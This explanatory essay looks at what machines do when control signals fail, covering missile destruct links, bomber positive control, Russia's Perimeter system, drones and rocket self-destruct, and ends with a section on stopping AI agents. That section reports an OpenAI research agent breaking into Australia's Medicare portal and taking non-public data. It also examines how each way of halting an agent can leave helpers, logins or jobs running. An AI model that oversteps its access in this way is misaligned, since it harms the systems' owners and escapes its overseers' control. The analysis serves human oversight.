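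The missile would also change its code from time to time and send the new one to the control centre. To hide the code, the missile would use a second random number, the key, which both ends already hold. It would compare the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. For example, a code of 011010 and a key of 110110 give 010011. An eavesdropper learns nothing from the result, but the control centre compares it with the key in the same way and gets 011010 back.

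#### Reaching the missile

The Earth's curve would hide a distant missile from any transmitter at home, so Frankel would have relayed the order through two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre. The power each one needs is surprisingly small:

P₀ = S × kTB × 4πR² / (Gσ)

The term kTB is the radio noise inside the receiver. Multiplying Boltzmann's constant (k), the receiver's effective temperature (T, here 300 kelvin) and its bandwidth (B, here 160 per second) gives 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. S is how many times stronger than this noise the signal must be. Ten is usually enough, but Frankel used 100 to allow for losses. R is the distance. G, here 158, measures how well the satellite's dish concentrates its beam on the Earth, and σ is the effective area of the missile's small antenna, about 8 square centimetres at a wavelength of 10 centimetres.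 The required power is just under 12 watts, roughly that of a bright LED bulb.

Frankel's formula allows for noise but not for jamming. By the same arithmetic, a one-watt transmitter on the right frequency, 1,000 kilometres from the warhead, would reach it about as strongly as the satellite would. But the people best placed to jam the signal are usually those underneath the missile, who want the order to get through, so jamming was always a smaller worry than a forged order.

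#### Stealing the code

Since guessing the codes is hopeless, a serious enemy would look for a spy to steal them. Frankel proposed storing the codes in groups at separate protected sites, so that a thief at one missile field could affect only a small part of the force. Each code could also be split into m pieces held at different centres, so that any n of them would be enough to rebuild it.

This kind of split can guard against both theft and loss. Suppose each centre has a 1% chance of leaking what it holds and a 10% chance of being out of action when the president needs it. If one centre holds the whole code, the chance of theft is 1% and the chance of being unable to send the code is 10%. If three centres each hold a piece and any two pieces are enough, those chances fall to 0.03% and 2.8%.

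These figures assume that leaks happen independently. Fletcher's committee had warned against that assumption in its U.S. Air Force report, noting that people in similar surroundings tend to behave alike and that aircraft hijackings come in spurts. One spy ring, or one flaw in equipment that all three centres share, could undo the benefit.

Frankel proposed a last protection for presidents who would want to hear that there was no risk at all. In peacetime and in a crisis, every missile would respond to its destruct code. Once a president had irrevocably decided on war, commanders could send a *disable code*, which would make the missile stop responding to the destruct code, and nobody could reverse this remotely. If the disable codes arrived first, an enemy could not use the destruct codes even after stealing all of them.

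### When the link is worth having

Power's objection and Frankel's answer come down to a comparison of two expected losses. A destruct link is worth having, on these considerations alone, if

W × A > F × D

W is the yearly chance of a wrongful launch, meaning one that is accidental, unauthorised or based on a mistake. A is the average loss that an abort would avert. F is the yearly chance that an enemy forges a stop order and cripples the force, and D is the loss if deterrence fails as a result.

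Nobody knows these quantities, but invented values can show what the argument depends on. Suppose W is one in 10,000, a wrongful launch would kill 10 million people, and an abort would work half the time. Then A is 5 million lives, and the left side is 500 lives a year. If a failed deterrent would kill 100 million people, the two sides are equal when F is one in 200,000.

| How the enemy gets the code | F, per year | F × D, lives per year | Better with the link? |
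|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses it, with 100 tries | 1 in 43 million | About 2 | Yes |
| Steals it | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| Steals it, but the disable code arrives first 99 times in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 100 | Yes |

On these numbers, the length of the code hardly matters. The result depends almost entirely on how likely theft is and on whether the disable code would work in time. Frankel's conclusion that there is no scientific or logical basis for rejecting the link on security grounds therefore goes too far. There is good reason to think nobody could guess the code, but how well an organisation keeps secrets for decades is not something we can calculate.

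The size of D is also debatable. According to Allen and Levin, submarines carry about half of the active American arsenal. If only the ICBMs had destruct links, an enemy with all their codes would still face the submarines and the bombers. If that reduced D to 10 million lives, the link would be worth having at any F below one in 20,000. It would make sense to start with ICBMs anyway, because they are the missiles that a president might fire in a hurry.

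W is no easier to estimate. No country is known to have launched a nuclear-armed ICBM by mistake since the first ones went on alert in 1959. But 67 years without such a launch only makes it unlikely that the yearly chance is above about 4%, so a wide range of estimates remains plausible. Engineering estimates don't help much. The Minuteman's specifications put the chance of an accidental launch so low that Fletcher's committee said such figures "have very little meaning", because it was far more likely that engineers had overlooked the worst way the system could fail. The same criticism applies to Frankel's tiny figure for the chance of a correct guess.

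W also changes with events. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) argues that it would jump after a first limited nuclear strike. A president worried about losing contact might release codes for many more missiles than the first order used, and crews could then fire them without further approval. Issuing new codes to an ICBM base often takes a full day. If commanders used the disable code to switch off every missile's destruct link when a limited war began, they would lose the power to stop a wrongful launch just when one was most likely. To avoid this, each missile would need its own disable code, and commanders would have to withhold most of the codes.

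### Unreliable equipment and hasty presidents

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that a destruct link would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links even more, and showed some preference for the destruct link if they had to choose. Frankel thought this was because a permissive action link can prevent a captain from firing, while a destruct link acts only after the captain's job is done. That explains their preference, but it doesn't address their worry about reliability.

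War planners already allowed for many missile failures. In the 1960s the Air Force assigned an average of 1.67 Minutemen to each target to be confident that one would arrive, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive collection. That implies that planners expected about six missiles in ten to reach their targets. A receiver that wrongly destroyed one missile in a thousand would barely change that figure. A fault common to every receiver could destroy many more, so the Minuteman's designers would have had to show that there wasn't one.

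The other objection is that leaders who can cancel a launch will be quicker to order one. Frankel thought a destruct link would improve *launch on warning*, the option of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. A president who launched on warning would have about 20 more minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to find out whether the attack was real. False alarms suggest that this time could be useful. Von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, quotes the command-and-control expert Bruce Blair on the two scariest American false alarms, which crews took eight minutes to cancel instead of the expected three. A missile launched during those eight minutes would still have been coasting when the alarm was canceled.

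Frankel answered the concern that presidents might "play chicken" with missiles they could abort by saying that forty years of nuclear history hardly made this a realistic scenario. This answer is weak because no president had such missiles in those years. The analysts of 1960 had treated the inability to recall a missile as a reason not to launch on a warning, and a destruct link would remove that reason. Presidents are also under pressure to act early. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces as the Cold War ended, on procedures that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Frankel also argued that the link would strengthen deterrence by making launch on warning more credible, but it can do so only if presidents become more willing to launch.

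How much more willing would they have to be before the link did harm? Let s be the chance that an abort works in time. A wrongful launch then ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, so the link reduces the danger only if

W₂ × (1 − s) < W₁

where W₁ is the chance of a wrongful launch without the link and W₂ the chance with it. If aborts work half the time, the benefit disappears once wrongful launches become twice as likely. If they work nine times in ten, it takes a tenfold increase. And this leaves out what the other side might do. Its leaders would see missiles rising towards them, and they might fire back before any abort order went out.

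Launch on warning also weakens the disable code. Frankel would not have sent the code after such a launch, because the president would still be deciding. So if the attack was real, the destruct links would stay live for many minutes, while the enemy had a strong reason to use them and might have stolen codes.

### The dispute since 2024

Allen and Levin revived the proposal in September 2024. They think officials have underestimated for two generations how well engineers can protect a missile's electronics and radio links. They propose a one-way link, so that the missile receives signals but never transmits, and they want the Pentagon to include it in Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III. Modern receivers can pick out very faint signals and reject interference. The link could be as slow as the GPS satellites' channel, which carries 50 bits a second and would take about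 two and a half seconds to send a 128-bit code, far too long for anyone to guess.

Their most useful change to Frankel's design is to load the codes and procedures into the missile immediately before launch, so that a spy would have no long-lived code to steal. But the safeguard then depends on the launch procedure. The safeguard would work if a president launched by mistake, because the crew would follow the rules and load a code that headquarters also held. A crew acting without orders might load a code that nobody else knew, or none at all, unless the equipment loaded the code automatically. Frankel's stored codes are easier to steal, but they would already be in the missile no matter who fired it.

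Allen and Levin also assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's microelectronics, citing the security of the government's own chip plant at Sandia National Laboratories and newer methods of protecting chips. That is a fair starting point for engineering, but it excludes part of what Power feared. They don't discuss the temptation to launch early either.

No published reply to their article has been found. A dispute in the magazine Arms Control Today that autumn dealt with a related question. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, objected to the claim that the United States had no system for dealing with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Costlow wrote that launch centres can send orders that inhibit a launch, and that there are also manual locks, safety pins and teams that look for ways to launch a missile without permission. All of these safeguards work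 only before launch. Von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, answered that the article had been about launches that a president authorises by mistake, with less than ten minutes to decide. Locks and pins would not help in that case, because the crew would remove them on a valid order, but a destruct link might.

Minuteman silos already accept one very dangerous kind of radio order. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, describes a backup system that lets an aircraft launch the missiles if the ground control centres are out of action. Those centres normally send a continuous signal that blocks the aircraft's commands. On 23 October 2010, a badly seated circuit card cut off all five centres in one squadron from their 50 missiles for a little under an hour. Without the blocking signal, the missiles could have responded to anyone who managed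 to imitate the aircraft's launch command.

Both sides can use this case. The Air Force evidently trusts codes to protect a radio channel on which a forged order could start a nuclear war, so it is hard to see why codes could never protect a channel for stopping a missile. But the failure came from a loose card, which no calculation about code lengths would have revealed. Investigators had traced similar trouble to another loose card in 1998, and the Air Force had not carried out some of their recommendations.

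Sentinel is the obvious opportunity to settle the matter, since security costs much less to build in at the design stage than to add later, as Borja stresses. The Air Force had planned to field the first missiles in 2029, but The War Zone's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry* reported in early 2026 that this schedule had slipped. A fact sheet from Air Force Global Strike Command describes fibre-optic cables between silos and launch centres, and a modular design that should make new technology easy to add. No public description found so far mentions an order that would reach the missile after launch. Sentinel could still have one, since the details of nuclear command links are secret, but nobody in government has publicly said that one is planned.

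## What should a machine do when no signal arrives?

A ballistic missile that receives no order after launch flies on to its target, while a bomber under positive control turns back. Designers have to choose this default in advance, because nobody can send a correction over a channel that has failed.

A machine can be designed to continue unless told to stop or to stop unless told to continue, and each design has a different weakness.

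| Default | If someone jams the channel | If someone forges an order |
|---|---|---|
| Continues unless told to stop | The stop order doesn't arrive, and the machine carries on | A forged stop order ends the mission |
| Stops unless told to continue | The order to proceed doesn't arrive, and the machine gives up | A forged order to proceed keeps the machine going |

Jamming usually takes only a strong enough transmitter on the right frequency, while forging an order requires the code. An ordinary fault can also silence a channel, so the jamming column describes the more common problem. Jamming makes the first machine unstoppable and the second useless, and which is worse depends on what the machine does.

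### Bombers that turned back

The Strategic Air Command adopted positive control to get its bombers off the ground before Soviet missiles could hit their bases. The U.S. Air Force's top-secret 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (Joint Chiefs of Staff) gives the reasoning. New radars would give little warning and would sometimes report false targets. Nobody would want to fire missiles on such a warning, because they "could not be turned back". Bombers could take off at once under positive control, which required their crews to turn for home at a set point unless they received the "go" word. On 1 March 1958 the chief of staff instructed the command to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency.

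Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes the procedure:

1. Radar shows something that nobody can identify, and the command's headquarters near Omaha sends its bases one of scores of prepared war plans.
2. The alert crews take off towards a fail-safe point, which differs from mission to mission.
3. A crew that reaches the point without a coded order to proceed turns round.
4. A crew that does receive an order checks it with its base, cross-checks the message and the frequency in case it is a decoy, and waits for a further order confirming it.

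Time reported that no bomber had ever reached its fail-safe point in an alarm caused by unidentified radar blips, and that commanders could call a bomber back at any moment until it dropped its bombs. But once a crew had its confirmed order, the default reversed and the bomber would continue unless told to stop. A jammed recall would have left it flying towards its target. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the system foolproof, which was true at best only up to the fail-safe point. That is also the last point at which accounts of Project Pluto's missile mention an abort order.

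Positive control made an attack less reliable, because any bomber that didn't receive the "go" word would turn back. In tests, the word reached 95% of the aircraft, so about five bombers in every hundred would have turned back when they were supposed to attack. The Air Force expected to improve that rate, but a real enemy would have tried to lower it by jamming the signal, since that would stop a bomber from attacking as effectively as shooting it down.

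Routine messages helped with this problem. Burr (2010) describes Head Start, a trial from September to December 1958 that kept B-52 bombers constantly in the air from a base in Maine. Headquarters sent the crews frequent coded messages that needed no answer, and a different version of the same message would have committed them to combat. A crew that kept receiving the routine messages had good evidence that its radio worked, so if no attack order arrived, probably nobody had sent one.

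The rule's main weakness was that it relied on crews to obey it. Burr quotes Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot, who wrote that the aircraft had no electronic interlock to keep the crew from arming and dropping the weapons, and that the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity was amazing in retrospect. The cross-checks protected against forged orders but could not stop a crew that had decided to attack. A safe default on orders also does not prevent accidents. Flying armed bombers around the clock became routine in the 1960s, and the programme ended after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, both times spilling radioactive debris.

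One worry is that leaders who can cancel a launch will order one more readily, and under positive control the Air Force did. The chief of staff ordered automatic take-offs because the bombers would turn back by default, and promised that the flights would not carry "the slightest risk" if the alarm was false. According to Time, the command scrambled its bombers constantly, and the United States sometimes put them in the air to influence a crisis, as it did over Suez in 1956. The Soviet Union complained publicly about the flights. None of them started a war, but they show that a safer default can lead people to take the first steps toward using a weapon far more often.

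### Perimeter and the meaning of silence

The Soviet Union built a system in which silence could help to trigger a launch. Western writers call it the Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which is strictly the name of one part. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains that since the early 1970s Soviet forces had mainly planned to retaliate after absorbing a first strike, which might kill the leaders who would have to give the order. The arrangement works as follows:

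1. After early-warning sensors detect an attack, the leadership can send a *preliminary command*, which enables the later transmission of a launch order.
2. Command posts wait for that launch order.
3. If they lose contact with the leadership and also have firm evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they can issue the order themselves.
4. Perimeter's command missiles fly over the country and transmit the order. Missiles in surviving silos then launch without any action by their crews.

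Silence alone does not trigger this system, so an enemy could not set it off just by jamming Moscow's radios. Requiring several conditions at once makes a mistake much less likely, but only if the conditions fail independently. Suppose the leadership has sent a preliminary command on a false warning. If the chance of losing contact in the next few hours is one in 100, and the chance of a false report of a nuclear explosion is one in 1,000, then both would happen in one out of 100,000 such crises. But a single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could both cut the links and set off the sensors.

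American intelligence watched a test of the system without at first realising what it was. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. On 13 November 1984, the general staff sent part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, which then sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka.

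Accounts differ on how much people have to do. Blair wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical steps and that the rest was automatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article in Wired, described one man in a bunker with a launch button. Podvig cites a complaint in a Soviet document that the proposal for a fully automatic mode was getting too little attention, which implies that the mode was not in use then. Even under that proposal, the mode would have been on only in a crisis. A retired Russian general, Victor Khalin, has since written that an upgraded command post can work in either mode.

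Podvig doubts that the distinction matters much at that stage. An officer instructed to turn a launch key when a red light comes on adds little to a wire that does the same job. Automation is more worrying earlier, when someone has to judge whether a warning is real. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the Soviet satellite warning system was originally meant to include a visual channel for an operator to assess the situation. The chief designers later dropped it, arguing that experts had written the algorithm, while operators had less training and might be emotional. People receiving a command did better than that argument suggests in at least one case, which Podvig retells from a book by Valery Yarynich. The Rocket Forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognised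 the error.

Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote the Wired article, said in an interview carried by KPBS (2009) that it was meant to relieve the pressure on leaders who thought they had ten minutes to respond to a radar warning that might be a flock of geese. If retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they could wait. Positive control gave the Americans the same benefit, but the Soviet Union got it by making the last stage harder to stop.

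The system still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty, though Ryabikhin notes that its capabilities remain officially unknown. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to trace a large upgrade of a command bunker in the Urals between 2018 and 2024, which included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Podvig accepts that the upgrade happened but disputes the word "reactivated", because he says Russia never switched the system off.

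The United States has treated silence similarly, with less machinery. According to Blair, some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

### Drones that lose their link

Drone operators call the loss of the control signal *lost link*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) glossary entry reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Lost Link (LL)* defines it as a loss of control after which the aircraft will perform "a predictable or planned maneuver". CFI Notebook's *Lost Link* lists the usual maneuvers as hovering, returning to the starting point and landing. A predictable maneuver matters more for a drone than for an ordinary aircraft with a broken radio because, as the FAA's *N 8900.227* (2013) points out,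 a drone has no pilot on board to look out for other traffic.

Someone has to decide how long a silence counts as a lost link. Radio links drop out all the time, usually for moments. If dropouts end at random and last m seconds on average, the share that last longer than t seconds is

e^(−t/m)

If signal dropouts last 5 seconds on average, a drone that waits 10 seconds before abandoning its mission will do so in about one dropout in seven. If it waits 30 seconds, that falls to about one in 400, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 600 metres in those 30 seconds with nobody in control.

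Planned manoeuvres don't always happen. An armed American Reaper drone lost contact with its controllers over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009 and flew towards Tajikistan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, repeated attempts to regain control failed, and a fighter hit its engine with a missile as a last resort. The controller regained the link at the last minute and deliberately crashed the drone. Four months earlier, a smaller Predator had lost its link and failed to return to base. Nobody found the aircraft or its crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

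In a NASA paper on drones that lose their control link, Fern also cites a Fire Scout helicopter drone that entered restricted airspace around Washington in 2010 and a secret RQ-170 drone that the United States lost in the Middle East in 2011. At the time, each aircraft and mission had its own lost-link procedure, so air traffic controllers could not rely on a common one. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, has since published guidance on what civilian drones should do when they lose the link, but it becomes official only if the FAA adopts it, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*.

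An opponent can also exploit a return rule. Anyone who can jam the link can send the drone home. The drone needs an accurate position to find its way back, so an opponent who also fakes the satellite navigation signal may be able to lead it somewhere else.

### Rockets that need no signal

Engineers can avoid relying on a signal by moving the decision on board. For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched each American rocket launch and pressed a button to destroy the rocket if it strayed. Since February 2017, some rockets have carried a computer that does this instead. It works out the rocket's position and speed, compares them with limits that safety staff set before launch, and destroys the rocket if those limits are crossed. The 45th Space Wing's *45th SW supports SpaceX's CRS-10 launch* describes the first such flight from the Air Force's main launch ranges.

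Jonathan O'Callaghan reports in Aerospace America that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while the computer takes milliseconds. A rocket moving at two kilometres a second travels six to ten kilometres in the time a person needs. The computer also keeps working after the rocket passes over the horizon.

It also removes some human failures. In May 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand lost contact with the first Electron rocket and destroyed it at an altitude of 224 kilometres. A programming error in ground equipment had caused the loss of contact. In 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course just after lift-off. According to a retired American officer whom O'Callaghan interviewed, the Chinese chose not to destroy it because they feared hitting valuable buildings nearby. The rocket crashed near a village, killing six people by the official count and hundreds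 by others.

The drawback is that nobody on the ground can overrule the computer. Gifford, in *New automated system ensures launch safety*, quotes a safety chief at Vandenberg as saying that ground transmitters cannot destroy a rocket on such a flight. An enemy therefore has no destruct signal to forge. But the method works only because a rocket's instruments can measure the data the computer needs. A missile's instruments can show that it is off course, but not that a president launched it because of a faulty radar report, so an onboard computer cannot replace recall.

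A machine's correct decision to destroy itself may not take effect immediately. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship went off course after taking off from Texas. The onboard system issued a destruct command, but the vehicle broke up only after what the FAA (2023) called "an unexpected delay". SpaceX said that all the detonators had fired as expected, but the rocket tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds. According to MyRGV (2023), Elon Musk called this "way too long" and thought the rocket needed a longer explosive cord. He also thought that thicker air lower down had probably helped to destroy it.

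Starship's destruct system acted on the command, unlike the one on the Snark that escaped in 1956, but the tanks held at first. Sending the command again would have achieved nothing because the charges had already gone off. The delay did no harm because the rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more testing of the destruct system, and the FAA required the company to complete those that affected public safety before flying again.

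### Jamming and weapons that finish the job alone

The war in Ukraine has pushed designers towards weapons that keep going when they lose their signal. Both armies use huge numbers of small attack drones that pilots steer by live video. Jammers cut the radio link, and hills and buildings block it as the drone descends, often in the last few hundred metres. A drone that went home whenever it lost its link would be nearly useless in these conditions.

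One answer is a small computer on the drone that takes over for the final approach, where the link to the pilot is most likely to fail. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the computer locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way even if the link is lost.

How much control the pilot gives up depends on when the computer takes over. A drone that locks on from one kilometre away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour arrives 36 seconds later. If the link has failed and a child steps into view during those seconds, the pilot cannot stop the drone. But the pilot chose the target less than a minute before the strike. A drone that searches an area for anything resembling a tank could strike long after the last human decision, and a mistake in its software could affect every drone of that type.

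The other answer to jamming is to keep the pilot in control. Since 2024, both sides have flown drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the video and the steering commands. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the pilot can turn the drone away until the last moment. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

Once a drone loses its link, the only controls left are those set beforehand. The operator can confine it to a particular area, set a time after which it may no longer attack, or approve one specific target. A small drone's battery is also a crude limit, since it lasts minutes rather than hours. US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that if they can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, they break off or request operator input before continuing.

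### Choosing a default

When a channel goes quiet, the machine can't distinguish between controllers who are content and controllers whose stop order is not getting through. Let p be the chance, given the silence, that they want it to stop. Let C be the harm if it wrongly continues and S the harm if it wrongly stops. Stopping is the better default if

p × C > (1 − p) × S

which is the same as p > S / (S + C). If bombing a city by mistake is a thousand times worse than turning back by mistake, a bomber should turn back even when the chance that its commanders want it home is only about one in a thousand. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should stop only when p is above one half.

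An enemy can change these numbers by jamming the channel, and will usually do so when the owner wants the machine to continue. That lowers p and makes wrongful stops frequent, which is why the drone makers in Ukraine moved away from stopping. A designer can make the channel harder to jam, as the optical fibre does, or have the machine look for other evidence of what its controllers would want. Perimeter's sensors look for such evidence, but there C includes starting a nuclear war by mistake, so the evidence would have to be extraordinarily good.

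For some machines, S is so large that they should almost never stop running just because a signal is missing. A ventilator that loses contact with the hospital's monitoring system should keep pumping air. The same goes for the pumps that cool a reactor after it shuts down.

In many of these cases, the designer can separate the mission from the functions that keep everyone safe. A bomber that turned back under positive control gave up its attack but kept its engines running, and a drone that loses its link can drop its task and still fly to a landing site. When no signal arrives, the machine should stop the functions that can do harm and keep the others running until it reaches a safe end state. The designer has to make sure it can get there without help. A hovering drone, for example, needs to start descending while it still has enough battery to land.

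Software can follow the same pattern. A program that loses contact with its operators while moving a company's records could finish or undo the current step and then start nothing new. A lease, a permission that expires unless someone renews it, can keep the program from starting new steps, but the program still needs enough time and access to finish or undo the current one.

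## What does it take to stop an AI agent that is already at work?

What a system does when it receives no signal matters when the control channel fails. With AI agents the channel usually works, but somebody still has to notice that the agent is going wrong and find a control that reaches all of it. A missile needs only one receiver, whereas an agent may consist of a program on one computer, a model on another and logins at a dozen companies, with a different person in charge of each.

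### Noticing in time

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody stopped it because nobody knew it was happening. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Then, at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

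OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Another 29 days passed before the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

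The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in, though it had left a small test file on the server at least long enough to read it back. A faster off-switch would have made no difference, because the agent had presumably finished weeks before anyone looked. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing OpenAI's own account, reports that the company found the breach while reviewing past activity after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

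Such searches are hard because there are so many runs. A monitor that wrongly flags only one run in 100,000 produces 10,000 false alarms for every billion runs, and somebody has to check them or trust another program to do it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

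Services Australia was less able than OpenAI to stop the agent. It could have taken its portal offline, but it didn't control the agent, and it couldn't ask OpenAI to stop an agent it didn't know about.

### Six places to halt an agent

Someone who notices a problem can halt the agent at several points. The table lists these points roughly in order of reach, with typical times measured from when the right person decides to act.

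| Measure | Who holds the control | How fast it acts | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the current step | The user | Seconds, or when the current action ends | Logins, scheduled jobs, helper agents |
| End the process | Whoever runs the harness | Seconds | Helpers on other machines, scheduled jobs, automatic restarts |
| Revoke passwords and keys | The owner of each account | Seconds to hours | The agent itself, and orders that other companies have accepted |
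| Block network access | Whoever runs the machine or network | Seconds to minutes | Programs on the same machine, jobs elsewhere |
| Withdraw the model | The company that serves it | Minutes | The harness, scheduled jobs, agents that switch to another model |
| Cut the power | Whoever runs the building or owns the computer | At once | Copies elsewhere, jobs at other companies |

Payments and messages that the agent has already sent survive all six.

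The gentlest measure is to interrupt the agent. The harness stops passing the model's actions to the tools, and the user can correct the instructions and let the work continue. Ending the process goes further because it shuts down the harness too. The user can do this to an agent running on a laptop, but if another company hosts the agent, that company has to end the process and make sure nothing restarts it.

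Helper agents are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent starts three helpers, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three, making 40 agents in all. If a stop order reaches each agent 95% of the time, the rate at which the "go" word reached the Air Force's bombers in tests, an average of two agents will carry on, and the chance that all 40 stop is only 13%.

Revoking keys avoids this problem if all 40 agents use the same account, because the account's owner can lock them out without knowing how many there are. That makes it a good second step after an interruption. It doesn't always work immediately, because many services give a program a temporary pass, often valid for an hour, and don't check again until it expires. The owner may have to end the active sessions as well as change the password. If an agent has access to a mailbox, a bank and a code store, the owner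 also has to lock it out of each one separately.

A network block cuts the agent off from every outside account, including forgotten ones. Since the model usually runs in another company's data centre, the block also cuts the agent off from its model, so the agent can't choose new actions. A script the agent has already started on its machine will still run to the end.

Website operators can also block an agent themselves, if they recognise it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that only seven publish the stable identifiers and network addresses a website would need to verify them. Six imitate an ordinary person using the Chrome browser. The operator of a website under attack from one of those six might not know that the visitor is an AI agent, let alone whom to contact.

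Withdrawing a model stops every agent that depends on it, including those doing nothing wrong. Nearly all the products in the Index run on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so one company's decision could halt a large part of the market. A government can force that decision, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. But nine of the products let customers choose among models from different companies. If one model is withdrawn, those customers can switch to another, and the agent can continue its task.

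Cutting the power works even on an agent that resists being stopped or has tampered with its other controls. This is practical for one computer in an office, but in a data centre it would also cut off other customers, and the service might resume the job on another machine.

### Jobs, purchases and messages

OpenAI's personal agents, called *dots*, give an idea of how much a stopped agent can leave behind. A dot keeps working on its own computer between conversations, and according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user can pause it at any time. OpenAI made dots available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026.

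Since the same day, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). So a user who pauses a dot because it seems to be following a scammer's instructions should also clear its cookies. OpenAI's help page for its earlier agent product, *ChatGPT agent*, lists three separate precautions: stopping a suspicious task immediately, clearing the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions, and regularly reviewing which apps the agent may use.

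Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that subscribers in the United States can also approve purchases by their dots, and that dots will soon have their own email addresses. A shop may refund a purchase, but a bank transfer is much harder to recover. Senders can't reliably recall an email, so they usually send a second one to correct it.

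Scheduled jobs are easier to forget because nothing is visibly running. ChatGPT users can set up a task that starts whenever a certain kind of message arrives in Gmail or Slack. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that they pause or delete it on a separate page rather than in the conversation. Users can also share such a task, and each recipient then schedules "an independent copy" under their own account and permissions, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT*. If ten colleagues have each copied a faulty task, the person who wrote it probably has to ask all ten to delete their copies.

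Some early users of ChatGPT's scheduled tasks couldn't cancel even their own tasks. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Can't stop task on ChatGPT 4o with scheduled Tasks*, one user had asked for a daily share price and was still receiving it weeks later, despite repeatedly telling ChatGPT to stop. Another believed that only the desktop version could change a task. These are a few complaints about a new feature, but they describe a clear order to stop that failed for an ordinary reason, which is that the user gave it in a place where it had no effect on the schedule.

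OpenAI has since added a default that works somewhat like a lease. CMOtech, citing the company's product notes, reports that unattended tasks may pause automatically after a period of inactivity and that a scheduled task can run no more than once an hour. The hourly limit gives people some time to notice a bad result before the next run.

### Halting an agent halfway through a database

Stopping the agent and everything it started can still leave its work in a dangerous state. Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move a million customer records from an old database to a new one. In batches of 1,000, the agent copies records to the new database, checks that they arrived, and deletes them from the old one. Each batch takes four seconds, so the job takes about 67 minutes. The agent has also scheduled an hourly email to tell customers that their accounts have moved.

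After half an hour, an employee notices that some postcodes have lost their leading zero, so 02139 has become 2139. By then the agent has moved 450,000 records and started on the next thousand.

Suppose the employee ends the process immediately, when the agent has copied the whole batch but deleted only 600 of those records from the old database. The old database now holds 549,400 records and the new one 451,000, with 400 customers in both. If one of those 400 changes their address, only one copy may change, and nobody will know later which is right. The shop's website still reads the old database, so it can't find 450,600 customers. The hourly email also keeps going out unless somebody remembers to cancel it.

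The damage here is limited because the agent copies records before it deletes them, so an interruption creates duplicates. If it had deleted them first, the same interruption could have destroyed up to 1,000 records.

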